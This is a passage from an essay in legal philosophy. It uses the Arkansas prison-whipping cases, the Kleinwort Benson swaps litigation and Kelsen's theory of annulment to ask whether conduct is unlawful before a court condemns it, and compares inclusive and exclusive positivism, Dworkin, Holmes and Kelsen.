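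Exclusive positivists can give this reply, but it departs from what Raz wrote about contracts. In *Raz on Gaps* (2003), Timothy Endicott points out that English law refuses to enforce some immoral contracts, yet English lawyers know that many contracts are conclusively binding. If every reference to morality opened a gap, even a contract to sell a used bicycle would remain in doubt until someone litigated it. Endicott finds it unsurprising that vague or inconsistent laws leave gaps, but he finds surprising Raz's further claim that judges have discretion whenever the law appeals to moral considerations. According to Adams, Endicott tries to save the sources thesis by limiting its surprising results to cases where the answer is indeterminate.

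Whether the whipping was already unlawful in 1966 depends on what counts as a gap in the law. For inclusive positivists, a gap exists only where morality itself has no definite answer, so if the strap was definitely cruel, there was no gap and the whipping was already unlawful. To maintain that the law was unsettled until the ruling, exclusive positivists have to say that a gap exists wherever social facts leave the application of the word "cruel" open, even if morality does not. Shared usage and a long line of precedents would then settle that burning someone alive is cruel, but nothing comparable would settle whether the strap was.

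A ruling may also leave a gap in the law. Adams asks what happens when a court interprets a moral clause in further moral language. Henley did this in 1965 when he required that whipping not be "excessive". On the exclusive view, that word gives later judges another directed power, and the law on how many lashes are excessive remains unsettled. The Board's cap of ten lashes was easier to apply, but it did not settle whether ten were too many. The 1968 decision largely avoided the problem because Blackmun described the forbidden conduct as use of the strap, which a guard can identify without making a moral judgment.

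### Why judges speak of finding violations

Blackmun wrote as if he had found an existing violation, which looks like evidence that the strap was unlawful before he ruled. Gardner, whom Adams quotes, attributes such wording to a "lawyers' code" in legal texts, which shortens the full statement of a norm. The full statement includes an instruction to some official to settle whether the conduct is immoral. On this account, a prisoner who alleges a violation is asking the court to determine that the strap is cruel and to forbid it, and a court that announces a violation has made that determination.

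Raz thought that what lawyers say hardly needs reinterpreting. He described the idea of directed powers as "the common view of the legal profession" and gave the example of free speech in the United States. Lawyers say that many Supreme Court decisions correctly apply the First Amendment and also that those decisions greatly extended the legal protection of speech. Raz thought both statements were true, because a court can reason well about the moral question it has to answer and still create new legal doctrine. On this view, Blackmun could have been right that the strap was cruel, and could have spoken of a violation as lawyers ordinarily do, while making new law.

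Adams disputes this reading of the First Amendment cases. He thinks such decisions matter because they change which statutes are valid, which is a fact about remedies and does not show that the right to free speech had no legal content until the court ruled. He also objects to Raz's account of constitutional rights. Raz maintained that a moral clause gives people a right to approach the courts and demand that they use their directed powers. But Jackson wanted not to be whipped. The Eighth Amendment appears to protect him from the whipping itself, and a right to ask a judge for protection is different and weaker.

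Adams's most serious objection concerns the judge's duty. If the law requires courts to forbid cruel punishments, as opposed to obscene or merely unjust ones, a judge must use the concept of cruelty to know what the law requires of her. If the strap was cruel in 1965, it seems that Henley already had a legal duty to condemn it, and that the content of that duty depended on a moral fact. In *Legality* (2011), Shapiro tries to avoid this conclusion by allowing that law can contain moral concepts while denying that moral facts determine its content. Adams thinks this distinction fails once a judge has to apply such a concept.

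An exclusive positivist can answer that Henley had a legal duty to decide the case by moral reasoning, but that morality, not law, determined which decision was right. This fits the foreign-law comparison, in which English law requires the judge to apply French law and French law determines the result. But it weakens the claim that courts were already bound to condemn the strap, because it implies that the law required them only to consider the strap's cruelty, while morality required them to condemn it. That distinction may be too fine for a theory that is supposed to explain how lawyers understand their own duties.

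Exclusive positivists also have trouble specifying which legal standards leave gaps. Raz first defined the sources thesis in terms of moral argument and later extended it to evaluative argument of any kind. He suggested that even a duty to raise social benefits in line with inflation might involve a moral judgment, because someone has to choose the best measure of inflation. Adams replies that choosing an index can have moral consequences without being a moral question. He also notes that courts treat moral limits on government much as they treat other limits, striking down a statute that prescribes a cruel punishment just as they strike down a tax that the federal government had no power to impose. If the narrow version of the thesis separates these cases, it makes a distinction that legal practice does not, and the wide version is no longer specifically about law and morality. The choice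 between versions does not affect the strap, because calling it cruel is both a moral and an evaluative judgment.

Adams rejects moral tests of validity, but he thinks exclusive positivists go too far in concluding that the content of law never depends on moral reasoning. Because he separates being unconstitutional from being invalid, he can say that the Eighth Circuit found an existing conflict between the Board's rules and the Eighth Amendment, and then invalidated the rules. This account fits how judges talk and the effect of their orders. It also avoids Gardner's code, because "cruel" in the amendment can have its ordinary meaning.

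His argument works best where a rule authorised the conduct, as the Board's rules did for Dean. If a guard had inflicted a cruel punishment of his own invention that no rule authorised, a court would have had no valid permission to remove. Adams could say that the guard violated a legal right the moment he inflicted the punishment. A strict exclusive positivist would still have to ask whether the punishment counted as cruel under the sources that existed at the time.

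## Dworkin and the declaratory tradition: the court finds a right that already existed

Long before philosophers argued about moral clauses, English lawyers held the declaratory view that courts find existing law. In the eighteenth century William Blackstone, in *Of the Laws of England*, described the common law as custom that people had followed for longer than anyone could remember. Judges swore to decide according to that custom, and their decisions were the best evidence of it, but a judge could mistake it. When later judges found an earlier decision manifestly absurd or unjust, they declared "not that such a sentence was bad law, but that it was not law".

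Blackstone's theory did not let judges reject whatever they thought unfair. English law at the time never allowed a man to inherit land from his half-brother. Blackstone conceded that a modern judge might think this a hardship, but custom had fixed the rule and judges could not change it. But if a court ruled that a man could seize land his younger half-brother had bought, later judges would say this had never been law. Blackstone also wrote that a decision turns what was "uncertain, and perhaps indifferent" into a permanent rule. That sounds closer to Raz's idea of a court settling an open question than to a court reporting an existing answer.

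Blackstone's version of the declaratory theory gives little support to Jackson's claim, because Blackstone located the law in custom, and American custom had tolerated the whipping of prisoners for generations. Anyone who thinks Jackson had a legal right in July 1966 has to base it on something other than custom.

### Dworkin's route to a similar answer

Dworkin found existing rights in the principles behind past legal decisions. In his article "Hard Cases" (1975) he imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability. Hercules works out the moral theory that best justifies the constitution, statutes and precedents of his legal system, and then asks what that theory implies for the parties. As Dyzenhaus puts it in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, the answer the theory gives is the right one, and the judge has a legal as well as a moral duty to give it. Real judges will do this less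 well than Hercules, but on Dworkin's account they are looking for rights the parties already have, even when no rulebook states them.

*Law's Empire* (1986) sets two tests for a judge's interpretation of the law. The interpretation must fit the legal record, accounting for enough of what legislatures and courts have done to count as an interpretation of that record. If more than one fits, the judge chooses the one that justifies the record best as a matter of political morality. Dworkin compared the judge to a novelist writing the next chapter of a book that others began, who must continue their story but also decide what would make it the best story it can be.

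In *Freedom's Law* (1996) he applied this method to constitutional rights. He argued that the people who enacted a moral clause laid down an abstract principle, and that their expectations about how it would apply are not part of it. Judges must still respect American legal history. In Dworkin's example, a judge who believes that justice requires everyone to have equal wealth may not read that belief into the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because nothing in that history would support it.

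### The strap under the two tests

A judge considering the strap in July 1966 could have read the Eighth Amendment in at least three ways. On a historical reading, it bans punishments that people thought cruel in 1791. On a safeguards reading, it permits whipping as long as prison officials control the practice properly. On a dignity reading, it bans punishments that degrade a person or cause suffering that no legitimate purpose requires, even if earlier generations accepted them.

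The historical reading fits the long acceptance of whipping but little else. In *Weems v. United States* (1910), the Supreme Court condemned a sentence of fifteen years' hard labour in chains for falsifying public records, and said that the ban on cruel punishment could acquire new meaning. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), it struck down the loss of citizenship as a punishment for wartime desertion, and the leading opinion based the clause on human dignity. The historical reading also doesn't explain why Henley, who was sympathetic to it, insisted on safeguards in 1965.

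The two remaining readings fit the past decisions almost equally well. The safeguards reading matches Henley's decision, the most recent one about the strap itself. The dignity reading better matches the Supreme Court's reasoning, but it requires treating some decisions that allowed whipping as mistakes. Dworkin allowed a judge to do that if the mistakes are few enough that she is still interpreting the record. The choice then depends mostly on justification. If the clause is meant to stop the state from degrading the people it punishes, a rule that lets a warden beat a man with a leather strap after a hearing serves that purpose badly. Jackson therefore had a right not to be whipped, and he had it at T2, because the Supreme Court cases all predate the whipping.

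A judge who thought careful whipping did not harm dignity would have reached the opposite result from the same record. Dworkin would say she was mistaken about Jackson's rights, but the mistake would be a moral one, which she could not correct by reading more cases.

### Where Dworkin parts from inclusive positivism

Dworkin and the inclusive positivist both say that the strap was already unlawful, but they disagree about why. The disagreement becomes clear if the facts are changed.

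If nearly all American judges in 1966 had shared Henley's historical approach, the inclusive argument would fail, because it depends on the judges' shared practice. For Dworkin, though, Jackson might still have had his right. Hercules would have to interpret the judges' practice as part of the record, but their agreement would not decide which interpretation was correct, because a whole profession can misunderstand the grounds of its own law.

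If there had been no Eighth Amendment, an inclusive positivist could say that the law contained no moral tests. Dworkin thought judges would still need moral reasoning to work out what the statutes and precedents required, since interpreting them means asking what would best justify them. He did not have to conclude that the strap would be illegal, because a clear statute authorising it might leave no room for another interpretation.

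Dyzenhaus reports that Dworkin went further in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he gave up picturing law and morality as two separate systems. He came to see legal rights as a branch of political rights, those that people may enforce on demand in court without further legislation. On this view, nobody has to adopt a rule of recognition that mentions morality in order to bring morality into the law.

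This closeness to morality creates a difficulty when the existing law is vicious. Dyzenhaus describes an objection that critics drew from apartheid South Africa. If the theory that best explains a racist legal order is a racist ideology, Dworkin's judge seems to have a legal duty to apply that ideology in hard cases. In 1984 a South African law professor and follower of Dworkin accepted this conclusion and urged the country's liberal judges to resign. Dworkin later replied that it hardly matters whether we call a very unjust rule invalid, or valid but too unjust to enforce, because either way judges should not enforce it. That may be enough for a judge deciding what to order, but it doesn't settle whether past conduct was lawful. An official who applied the rule broke the law if the rule was invalid, but obeyed it if the rule was valid. If the Supreme Court had spent a century holding that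 convicts have no rights, Dworkin would need a clearer answer about Captain Dean's conduct.

### Is it unfair to create a duty after the event?

Dworkin also argued that his rivals' view makes courts look unjust. If no law covers a dispute until a judge decides it, the loser had no legal duty when he acted, and the judge holds him liable for breaching a duty created afterwards. In "Hard Cases", Dworkin treated this as a reason to think that judges in such cases enforce rights that already exist.

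If Jackson had sued Dean for damages instead of an injunction and won in 1968, Dean would have had to pay for using the strap in 1966. If the law was unsettled in 1966, he would have paid for breaking a legal duty he did not have at the time.

Hart replied in the *Postscript* that the complaint about retrospective lawmaking applies only where a court defeats justified expectations. It may have force when a court overrules clearly established law, but in a hard case, by definition, the loser had no such law to rely on. This answers the complaint about surprise fairly well, since a careful lawyer would have told Dean after Henley's ruling that the question was open.

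Dean would have had no better warning under Dworkin's own theory, because a right that nobody could confidently identify in 1966 would have surprised him just as much as a new one. Dworkin accepted that a ruling on an uncertain claim will disappoint somebody, and he argued that the party with the stronger case had the better justified expectation. But his main complaint was about holding someone liable for a breach that never happened. Hart's reply largely leaves that unanswered, because a person who knows the law is unsettled can still object to having a duty backdated to cover him.

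An exclusive positivist has a reply to this too. If the strap was cruel, Dean already had a moral duty not to use it. A court that orders him to compensate Jackson gives legal force to that duty, and he can hardly complain that he was free to be cruel. This seems persuasive for compensation, but it is weaker for criminal punishment, because most legal systems refuse to punish people for conduct that was not yet a crime, however bad it was. The reply also works only if the loser breached a moral duty, and in many hard cases, such as those about tax, contracts or the powers of local councils, the loser may not have.

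Together, the two replies show that a court could fairly order Dean to pay even if Jackson had no legal right in 1966, but they don't show that he had none. Dworkin's argument is therefore weakest for moral clauses, where the exclusive positivist can point to an existing moral duty, and stronger for ordinary private disputes.

### The bank that paid under void contracts

English judges faced the question of backdated law directly in an ordinary dispute. Between 1982 and 1985 the bank Kleinwort Benson made interest rate swaps with four local councils, which were contracts to exchange payments that depended on interest rates. Everyone thought the contracts were valid. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled in *Hazell v. Hammersmith* that councils had no power to make swaps, so the contracts were void. Kleinwort Benson recovered £388,114, but another £423,094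 fell outside the usual six-year time limit. To recover the rest, the bank had to show that it had paid by mistake, because the limit for mistaken payments starts only when the payer could have discovered the mistake.

In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council* (1998), the judges decided by three to two that the bank had been mistaken when it paid, years before *Hazell*. Lord Goff, in the majority, agreed that the old declaratory theory was a fiction if it meant that judges reveal an ideal common law that had always existed. But he kept a weaker version, in which the law a judge states applies to all comparable cases, whenever the events took place. He thought the bank was plainly mistaken because it had believed it was bound to pay, and under the law that courts now applied to the date of payment, it was not.

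Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that *Hazell* applied to past contracts but objected that "retrospection cannot falsify history". He imagined someone who pays in 1990, relying on a 1930 Court of Appeal decision that the House of Lords overrules in 1997. The payer understood the law correctly in 1990, and a later ruling cannot change what was in his mind. Lord Lloyd, the other dissenter, thought such a payer had merely failed to predict a change in the law. He called the declaratory theory a fairy tale and warned that the majority's decision would reopen old transactions. His worry proved well founded, because later courts extended the decision to tax and companies could then claim back payments made as long ago as 1973, as the UK Supreme Court recounts in *Test Claimants in the Franked Investment Income Group Litigation* (2020).

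When he began considering the case, Lord Hoffmann thought that a person who acts on a settled view of the law is right at the time, and that a person who acts on a merely tenable view is "neither right nor wrong". The second part of this is very close to what Raz said about unsettled law. Hoffmann changed his mind because of the purpose of the bank's claim. He pictured a lawyer telling a client that his contract had always been void, but that he could not have his money back because he had made no mistake in thinking it valid. The client would find this baffling in a branch of law that exists to reverse unjust gains. Hoffmann added that whether a later ruling makes an earlier belief count as a mistake depends on the legal context.

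For that reason the case gives Dworkin less support than the result suggests. All five judges treated the swaps as void from the start, but none relied on a right that had existed undetected. The majority reached a declaratory result from a rule about how far back rulings apply, a rule that a positivist can accept. The contracts' validity also depended on the meaning of a local government statute, not a moral clause.

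Browne-Wilkinson mentioned a case closer to Dean's, in which a prison governor had calculated a woman's release date as several earlier rulings required. A later ruling changed the method, which meant she had spent 59 days too long in prison. The Court of Appeal held the governor liable, though its senior judge called the outcome "highly artificial". Browne-Wilkinson distinguished the lawfulness of her detention, which the new ruling governed, from what people had believed at the time. The same distinction would allow a court to hold that Dean whipped Jackson unlawfully while accepting that he had made no mistake about the law as judges then stated it.

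The legal philosopher John Finnis defends a fuller declaratory view. He approved of *Kleinwort Benson* in a lecture at Gray's Inn, one of London's societies of barristers, and returned to it in a reply to his critics for the Judicial Power Project. He was interested in a different part of the decision. To help the bank, the judges had to abolish an almost two-hundred-year-old rule that nobody could recover money paid under a mistake of law. Finnis thinks a top court may declare that such a rule was always a mistaken view, but only if it was out of line with principles that comparable parts of the law acknowledged both at the time of the ruling and when the dispute arose. According to the Judicial Power Project's summary of the lecture, he takes the declaratory theory as an account of judges' responsibility and thinks it is inaccurate as history.

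By this standard, *Kleinwort Benson* is a closer case than Finnis's approval suggests. Goff based the abolition on the principle against unjust enrichment, which the House of Lords accepted only in 1991, after the bank had made its last payment. The principle was established by the time the bank sued, but the bank already had its right when it paid only if, as Dworkin holds, a principle can belong to the law before the highest court acknowledges it.

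The case against the strap meets that test more easily, because *Weems* and *Trop* had both condemned degrading punishments before Dean whipped Jackson. Finnis also says, in his reply for the Judicial Power Project, that a provision using a word like "cruel" directs judges to the criterion of cruelty, not to "their own attitudes as facts about themselves". A judge following him in 1968 would ask whether the strap had been cruel in 1966, and would condemn it only if an earlier court should have done the same. An exclusive positivist could welcome that as a sensible limit on how judges make new law, and still deny that Dean had broken any law when he whipped Jackson.

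## Holmes and Kelsen: illegality depends on what courts do

Holmes and Kelsen both make legality depend on courts, but they can disagree about the same rule. If a court in July 1966 had been 99 per cent certain to condemn the Board's rules the next morning, Holmes would have called the strap all but unlawful already, while Kelsen would have called the rules fully valid until the court ruled.

### Holmes: a duty is a prediction

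In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes observed that people pay lawyers because judges can call on the power of the state, and people want to know when it might be used against them. He therefore defined a legal duty as "nothing but a prediction" that someone who does certain things will suffer for it by the judgment of a court. He advised anyone who wants to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" does, who doesn't care what is right but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law the "witness and external deposit of our moral life", and used the bad man only to separate legal questions from moral ones.

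Holmes distrusted moral words in the law and often wondered whether lawyers would do better without them. He warned against assuming that the moral rights of man are also rights under the Constitution. So for Holmes, the word "cruel" in the Eighth Amendment matters because judges will read it and lawyers must predict how they will apply it. The word does not make cruelty itself a test of legality.

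Suppose two identical whippings took place, one in the 1930s and one in the 1960s, and a good lawyer would have put the chance of a federal court condemning the strap at 10 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. (The figures are invented, and 80 per cent may be too high for Dean, since Henley had declined to ban whipping the year before.) If condemnation would cost the man with the strap $1,000, the expected cost of a whipping is $100 in the 1930s and $800 in the 1960s. The bad man can use these figures. Holmes remarked that such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount, and it isn't odd for a tax to rise.

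It is much odder to say that the duty not to whip went from 10 to 80 per cent. Jackson would want to know whether Dean broke the law, and a probability would not tell him. A doctor who is 80 per cent sure that an arm is broken does not think the arm is 80 per cent broken. If a duty existed whenever condemnation was more likely than not, the strap might become unlawful on the day a lenient judge retired, even though the whippings, the Constitution and the precedents had not changed. The odds also depend on who is forecasting. A lawyer who knew the judges of the Eighth Circuit would have given a different figure from one who had only read Henley's opinion, and it is hard to believe that Dean's duty varied with the lawyer he asked.

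Read literally, Holmes's definition also makes a legal duty depend on how likely someone is to sue. If a prison stopped its inmates from writing to lawyers, the risk of an adverse judgment would fall almost to zero, and the duty would nearly disappear too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) quotes a warning from Albert Alschuler's *The Descending Trail* (1997) that people who adopt the bad man's outlook come to assume that an easily evaded law is not law. A defender of Holmes can avoid this problem by asking what a court would decide if someone brought the case. That theory is better, but it no longer tells the bad man what he wanted to know, which is what courts are likely to do in fact.

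### The judge and the obedient official

When Blackmun asked himself in 1968 whether the strap was unlawful, he cannot have been trying to predict his own decision. If the law were only a forecast of what his court would do, any answer he and his colleagues chose would have been right. He could have tried to predict how the Supreme Court would rule, and American judges sometimes do make such forecasts. For example, a federal court applying state law makes an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule if the state's own decisions are inconclusive. But Supreme Court justices have no higher court to predict.

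Holmes could reply that he was defining law for people who appear before judges or advise clients, and that he gave judges a different job. He thought every disputed judgment rests on a choice between competing social ends, which judges tend to hide behind the language of logic. He complained that they had failed to recognise "their duty of weighing considerations of social advantage". This at least gives Blackmun a way to decide. But Holmes can hardly have meant that a court will make a judge suffer for neglecting this duty. He needed a kind of duty that his definition leaves out, and if judges can have such a duty, it is not obvious why a prison captain cannot have one too.

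Officials sometimes stop a practice before any court has condemned it, as the Arkansas Board did when it resolved in February 1968 to abolish corporal punishment. Suppose one member voted for the resolution because he believed the Eighth Amendment forbade whipping. Holmes recognised two motives for compliance, fear of the consequences and conscience, and he placed conscience outside the study of law. This member might have had neither motive, if he thought whipping did prisoners good and would have voted to end it even if certain that none of them would ever sue. He would then have had what Hart called the internal point of view, accepting a rule as a standard for his own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court, so officials who follow them cannot simply be predicting what courts will decide.

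The member's vote shows that Holmes's definition misdescribes what people mean when they say they have a legal duty, because the member was not making a prediction. The vote does not prove that the strap was already unlawful, since he could have been wrong about the Eighth Amendment, and an exclusive positivist would say that he was really making a moral judgment.

Holmes's view is easier to defend as advice about how to act than as a theory of what law is. O'Keefe and colleagues, writing about what AI systems should do when the law is unclear, note that people may be justified in relying on predictions even if the prediction theory is false. An 80 per cent chance that a court would condemn whipping would have been a good reason for Dean to stop using the strap, whether he took it as evidence that whipping was already unlawful or as a warning that it soon would be.

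Even as advice, prediction needs limits. O'Keefe and colleagues say a forecaster should not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, although both affect what a court will in fact do. They also say a judge making an Erie guess should not rely on a colleague's willingness to take bribes. These exclusions make sense only if the forecaster is trying to predict what a court would decide on proper legal grounds. To make that prediction about the strap, a lawyer would have had to study the reasons for and against calling it cruel, much as Blackmun did.

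### Kelsen: valid until annulled

For Kelsen, a legal norm is valid because a higher norm authorised someone to make it, whatever courts are likely to do, and the chain of authority runs up to the constitution. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, he argued that to treat the constitution itself as binding, one has to presuppose a further "basic norm", which makes the act of creating the constitution a source of law. Below the constitution, according to an essay translated in *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, law-making continues through statutes, decrees, judicial decisions and individual administrative acts, until someone carries them out. In Arkansas the chain ran from the Board's rules through the head warden's sentence to Dean's use of the strap.

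In Kelsen (1942), in *Judicial Review of Legislation*, the argument that such rules cannot be void from the start has three steps:

1. To say that a legal act is null, one has to say who is competent to establish that it is null.
2. To avoid anarchy, legal systems normally give this power to particular authorities, such as courts.
3. Until such an authority acts, the rule exists in law, since a court cannot pass judgment on something that does not legally exist.

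A ruling of unconstitutionality is therefore always "constitutive", meaning that the ruling itself makes the rule invalid. Anyone who disobeys the rule before then, believing it unconstitutional, risks the court disagreeing. Kelsen applied this to rules made by administrative bodies as well as to statutes, so it covers the Arkansas Board. He also found an earlier American version of his view in *Wellington*, an 1834 Massachusetts decision in which the court thought it more accurate to call an unconstitutional statute voidable than void.

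Kelsen accepted that a legal system could let a court annul a rule retroactively. If the Eighth Circuit had done this, a lawyer could have said in 1969 that the Board's rules gave Dean no authority in July 1966. The ruling would have made that statement true, although it would have been false if made in July 1966. But Blackmun's order dealt only with future whippings, so on Kelsen's view Jackson's whipping remained permitted. Kelsen also doubted that American courts could properly backdate an annulment, because he regarded annulment as a kind of legislation and the Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws. The Austrian constitutional court, whose design he influenced, annulled statutes mainly for the future.

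The third step is the weakest. A court can examine a forged will and hold that it was never a will. Kelsen would be right that somebody competent has to settle the matter, since the forgery looks like a will, but that does not make it a valid will before the hearing. Kelsen even allowed that a legal system could empower every individual to establish that an act is null. If American law gave Dean that power over the Board's rules, they could reasonably be described as "void from the start". Whether it did is a question about American law, which the general argument about nullity cannot answer.

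Kelsen's claim raises a further difficulty if it extends from rules to conduct. In *Legislación de excepción*, Chahuan Zedan (2017) reports that Kelsen thought court judgments constitute facts as well as norms. Taken strictly, this would mean that Captain Mayes's whipping of Ernst without the required hearing was not unlawful until a court found it so, and that a burglar commits no offence before his conviction. Kelsen can more plausibly be read as saying that the state can impose legal consequences on Mayes only once a competent body has found that he broke the rules.

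### A statute that companies ignored

Kelsen knew that Americans did not always treat an untested statute as binding. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required companies that controlled gas and electricity suppliers to register with the federal government. The companies thought the Act unconstitutional, and Kelsen reports that they ignored it from the day it came into force.

The government largely accepted this. In October 1935 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed companies to register while reserving their constitutional rights, and to treat their registration as void if that reservation failed. In November the Attorney General told federal prosecutors not to enforce the Act's criminal provisions until its constitutionality was assured. On the same day the Postmaster General announced that unregistered companies could keep using the mails until the Supreme Court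 decided.

If the Act was fully valid until annulled, it is hard to see why the officials responsible for it held back. Kelsen answered that both sides were counting on the later ruling to apply retroactively, which he considered legally "more than questionable". The officials wanted to spare the companies hardship if they lost. This explains their caution without assuming that the Act was already void. But Kelsen also admitted that such a lawsuit creates a "period of doubt and uncertainty" about a statute's validity, whose legal effect he could hardly define. Under his own theory, there should have been no doubt, since no court had annulled the Act. He blamed American procedure and cited the uncertainty as one reason for giving a single court the power to annul statutes.

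### Does the constitution permit its own violation?

Kelsen still had to explain how a rule that conflicts with the constitution could be valid. If validity means authorisation by a higher norm, and the Eighth Amendment forbids cruel punishments, nothing seems to authorise a rule that prescribes one. He discussed the problem in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) and in the second edition of his *Pure Theory of Law* (1960). As Chahuan Zedan explains, he concluded that a constitution tacitly gives lawmakers two options. They may follow its stated limits, or depart from them and make rules that are valid until a competent body annuls them. Kelsen compared the law to King Midas, because whatever it touches becomes law. Scholars call his two-option account the tacit alternative clause, or alternative authorisation.

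Applied to Arkansas, the full constitutional norm would read roughly, "Do not authorise cruel punishments, but if you do, the authorisation stands until a court annuls it." The prohibition seems to have become a permission. The Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin objected that if officials have authority to do either, they can never breach the norm, and it no longer guides them. The Spanish jurist Juan Ruiz Manero added that Kelsen's hierarchy collapses, since higher norms would no longer control lower ones. Other critics asked why the tacit clause should cover only procedure and content. If it also covered who makes the law, a prisoner's rules for Cummins would be as valid as the Board's.

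Kelsen accepted part of this. He wrote that if a constitution treats unconstitutional statutes as valid and provides no way to annul them, its limits are optional, even if the text appears to make them binding. Where a court can annul such statutes, he thought the constitution favours rules that respect its limits. His 1942 article mentioned a second safeguard, holding the officials who made an unconstitutional rule personally responsible. That preserves a real difference between following the limits and breaking them. It also makes "authorisation" a strange word for the officials' power to break them, because people are not usually held responsible for doing what they had authority to do.

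A better reply distinguishes having a power from having permission to use it. A shop manager who sells a coat at half price may bind the shop to the sale, even though she has broken her employer's instruction never to give discounts. Likewise, the Board may have had the power to make effective rules about the strap but a duty not to make them. On this reading, Kelsen's device describes what happens to the rules if the Board violates the Eighth Amendment, and does not permit the Board to violate it.

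Chahuan Zedan thinks Kelsen should have dropped the supposed clause and described how legal systems work. Officials issue rules that others consider unconstitutional, and those rules have legal effects until someone with the power to remove them does so. In her view, a rule legally exists if an apparently competent authority issued it, but it is valid only if it satisfies every higher norm. Bulygin, like Waluchow, separated a rule's validity from the duty to apply it, and reached a similar result. He also thought Kelsen had confused the finality of a court's decision with its correctness. Either correction explains why guards in Arkansas followed the Board's rules in 1966, but both allow that the rules were already invalid, which Kelsen had denied.

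Kelsen had a theoretical reason for resisting this. The Italian philosopher Paolo Comanducci defends the tacit clause as an assumption that let Kelsen acknowledge unconstitutional laws while presenting the law as a consistent whole. Kraevsky (2025) explains in *Between holism and realism* that, in Kelsen's classical theory, conflicts between norms exist only in the raw legal material, and a jurist who interprets it properly must remove them. Kraevsky finds the main arguments against alternative authorisation vulnerable.

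But Kelsen later abandoned the demand for consistency. Carpentier's *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* describes Kelsen's late view that two equally valid norms can conflict. In Kraevsky's account, Kelsen compared them to two forces pulling on one point in opposite directions. He held that both norms remain valid unless a further norm of the system abolishes one of them.

If that view extends to conflicts between a constitution and the rules below it, Kelsen no longer needs a hidden permission to explain why the Board's rules were in force. Dean could then have both obeyed a valid rule and violated a valid constitutional ban by giving the eight lashes. This is close to Adams's position that a rule can be unconstitutional before a court invalidates it. Kelsen would still have insisted that only a legally authorized body's reading of the word "cruel" has legal effect, so neither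 Dean's nor Jackson's opinion of the strap could have settled whether there was a conflict.

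## Moral standards that are disputed, vague or changing

Holmes and Kelsen can say when a punishment became unlawful without deciding whether it was cruel. For inclusive positivists and Dworkin, the strap was unlawful in July 1966 only if it was already true that the strap was cruel. That claim is doubtful if nothing makes moral judgments true, if the word "cruel" is too vague to settle whether it applies to the strap, or if the answer changed between the punishment and the ruling.

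### If cruelty is not a fact

In the *Postscript*, Hart wrote that legal theory should leave open whether moral judgments have what Dworkin had called "objective standing", meaning roughly that they can be true whatever anyone thinks. He conceded that if moral judgments lack objective standing, a clause that requires judges to apply a moral test gives them no existing law to find, and they make law when they apply it. Hart therefore had to leave open whether moral clauses ever work as inclusive positivists say.

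He thought the answer made no practical difference to a judge, who has to make the best moral judgment he can either way. That is true of Blackmun in 1968, but the answer matters a great deal to Dean. If cruelty is a fact, Dean may have broken the law when he used the strap. If it isn't, the word "cruel" could refer in 1966 only to people's attitudes to whipping, and those conflicted.

In 1999, Kenneth Himma argued in *Incorporationism and the Objectivity of Moral Norms* that inclusive positivism has to assume that morality is objective, while Matthew Kramer argued in *In Defense of Legal Positivism* that it does not have to. The argument for Himma's view is that if no punishment is really cruel, none meets the condition "unlawful if cruel", and the clause forbids nothing until judges supply their own standards. Shared conviction can support Kramer's view. If every official in a country regards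 branding as cruel, they will all apply the test to it in the same way, and people can rely on that whether or not anything beyond the officials' agreement makes them right.

Officials' shared conviction could not have settled the case of the strap, because Henley and Blackmun disagreed about it. Relying on shared conviction also turns the moral test into a social one. If branding is unlawful because officials all think it cruel, a sociologist could find out what the law is without any moral argument, and an exclusive positivist would have no reason to object. The claim that Dean had already broken the law therefore seems to need the assumption that Himma identified.

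José Juan Moreso, a Spanish legal philosopher, published a defence of inclusive positivism in 2001 and believed then that it could support Hart's position. He now argues that Hart's account collapses into exclusive positivism whether or not moral standards are objective, at least as Hart seems to have understood that choice. This criticism concerns Hart's version of the theory, so someone willing to say outright that some punishments are objectively cruel can still argue that the strap was already unlawful.

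Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no fact to find. When engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe, one of them is right. But engineers can test the bridge under load, and no comparable test exists for cruelty. Dworkin thought this difference didn't matter. In his view, calling the strap "objectively" cruel only repeats, with more emphasis, that it is cruel. Anyone who denies that the strap is cruel has to give moral reasons, such as that the pain was slight or the punishment deserved.

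Exclusive positivism does not depend on the outcome, and Raz himself believed that moral judgments can be true.

### Borderline punishments

Even if cruelty is objective, the word "cruel" may be vague. Representative William Smith of South Carolina complained in Congress in 1789 that the Eighth Amendment's wording was "too indefinite", as Ryan recounts. Locking a prisoner alone in a dark cell for an hour is not cruel, and doing it for thirty years surely is. But it is hard to believe that it becomes cruel on one particular day. For some periods in between, there may be no fact about whether it is cruel, however well people understand morality.

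Suppose prison rules authorise both a thirty-year period and a borderline period of some weeks, and no court has ruled on either.

| View | Thirty years alone in the dark | A borderline period |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive positivism | Already unlawful, if officials treat cruelty as the test | No answer until a court gives one |
| Exclusive positivism | Already unlawful only if ordinary usage or earlier rulings settle that it is cruel | Unsettled until a court rules |
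| Dworkin | The prisoner already has a right against it | There is almost always a right answer, though it may be very hard to find |
| Holmes | Unlawful, because any good lawyer would predict condemnation | As uncertain as the lawyer's forecast |
| Kelsen | The rules authorising it are valid until a competent body annuls them | The same |

The two kinds of positivist give the same answer in the borderline case unless, as some philosophers of language think, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. If those philosophers are right, an inclusive positivist would have to say that even the borderline punishment was already lawful or unlawful, though no court could find out which.

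Dworkin thought lawyers could also deal with vagueness by adopting a principle for borderline cases. He imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts void, and a contract that is a borderline case. Lawyers might accept that such a statute voids only contracts to which the word definitely applies, which would make this contract valid. A similar principle would make borderline punishments lawful, but a principle that gave prisoners the benefit of the doubt would make those punishments unlawful. Lawyers would need some reason to choose one principle over the other.

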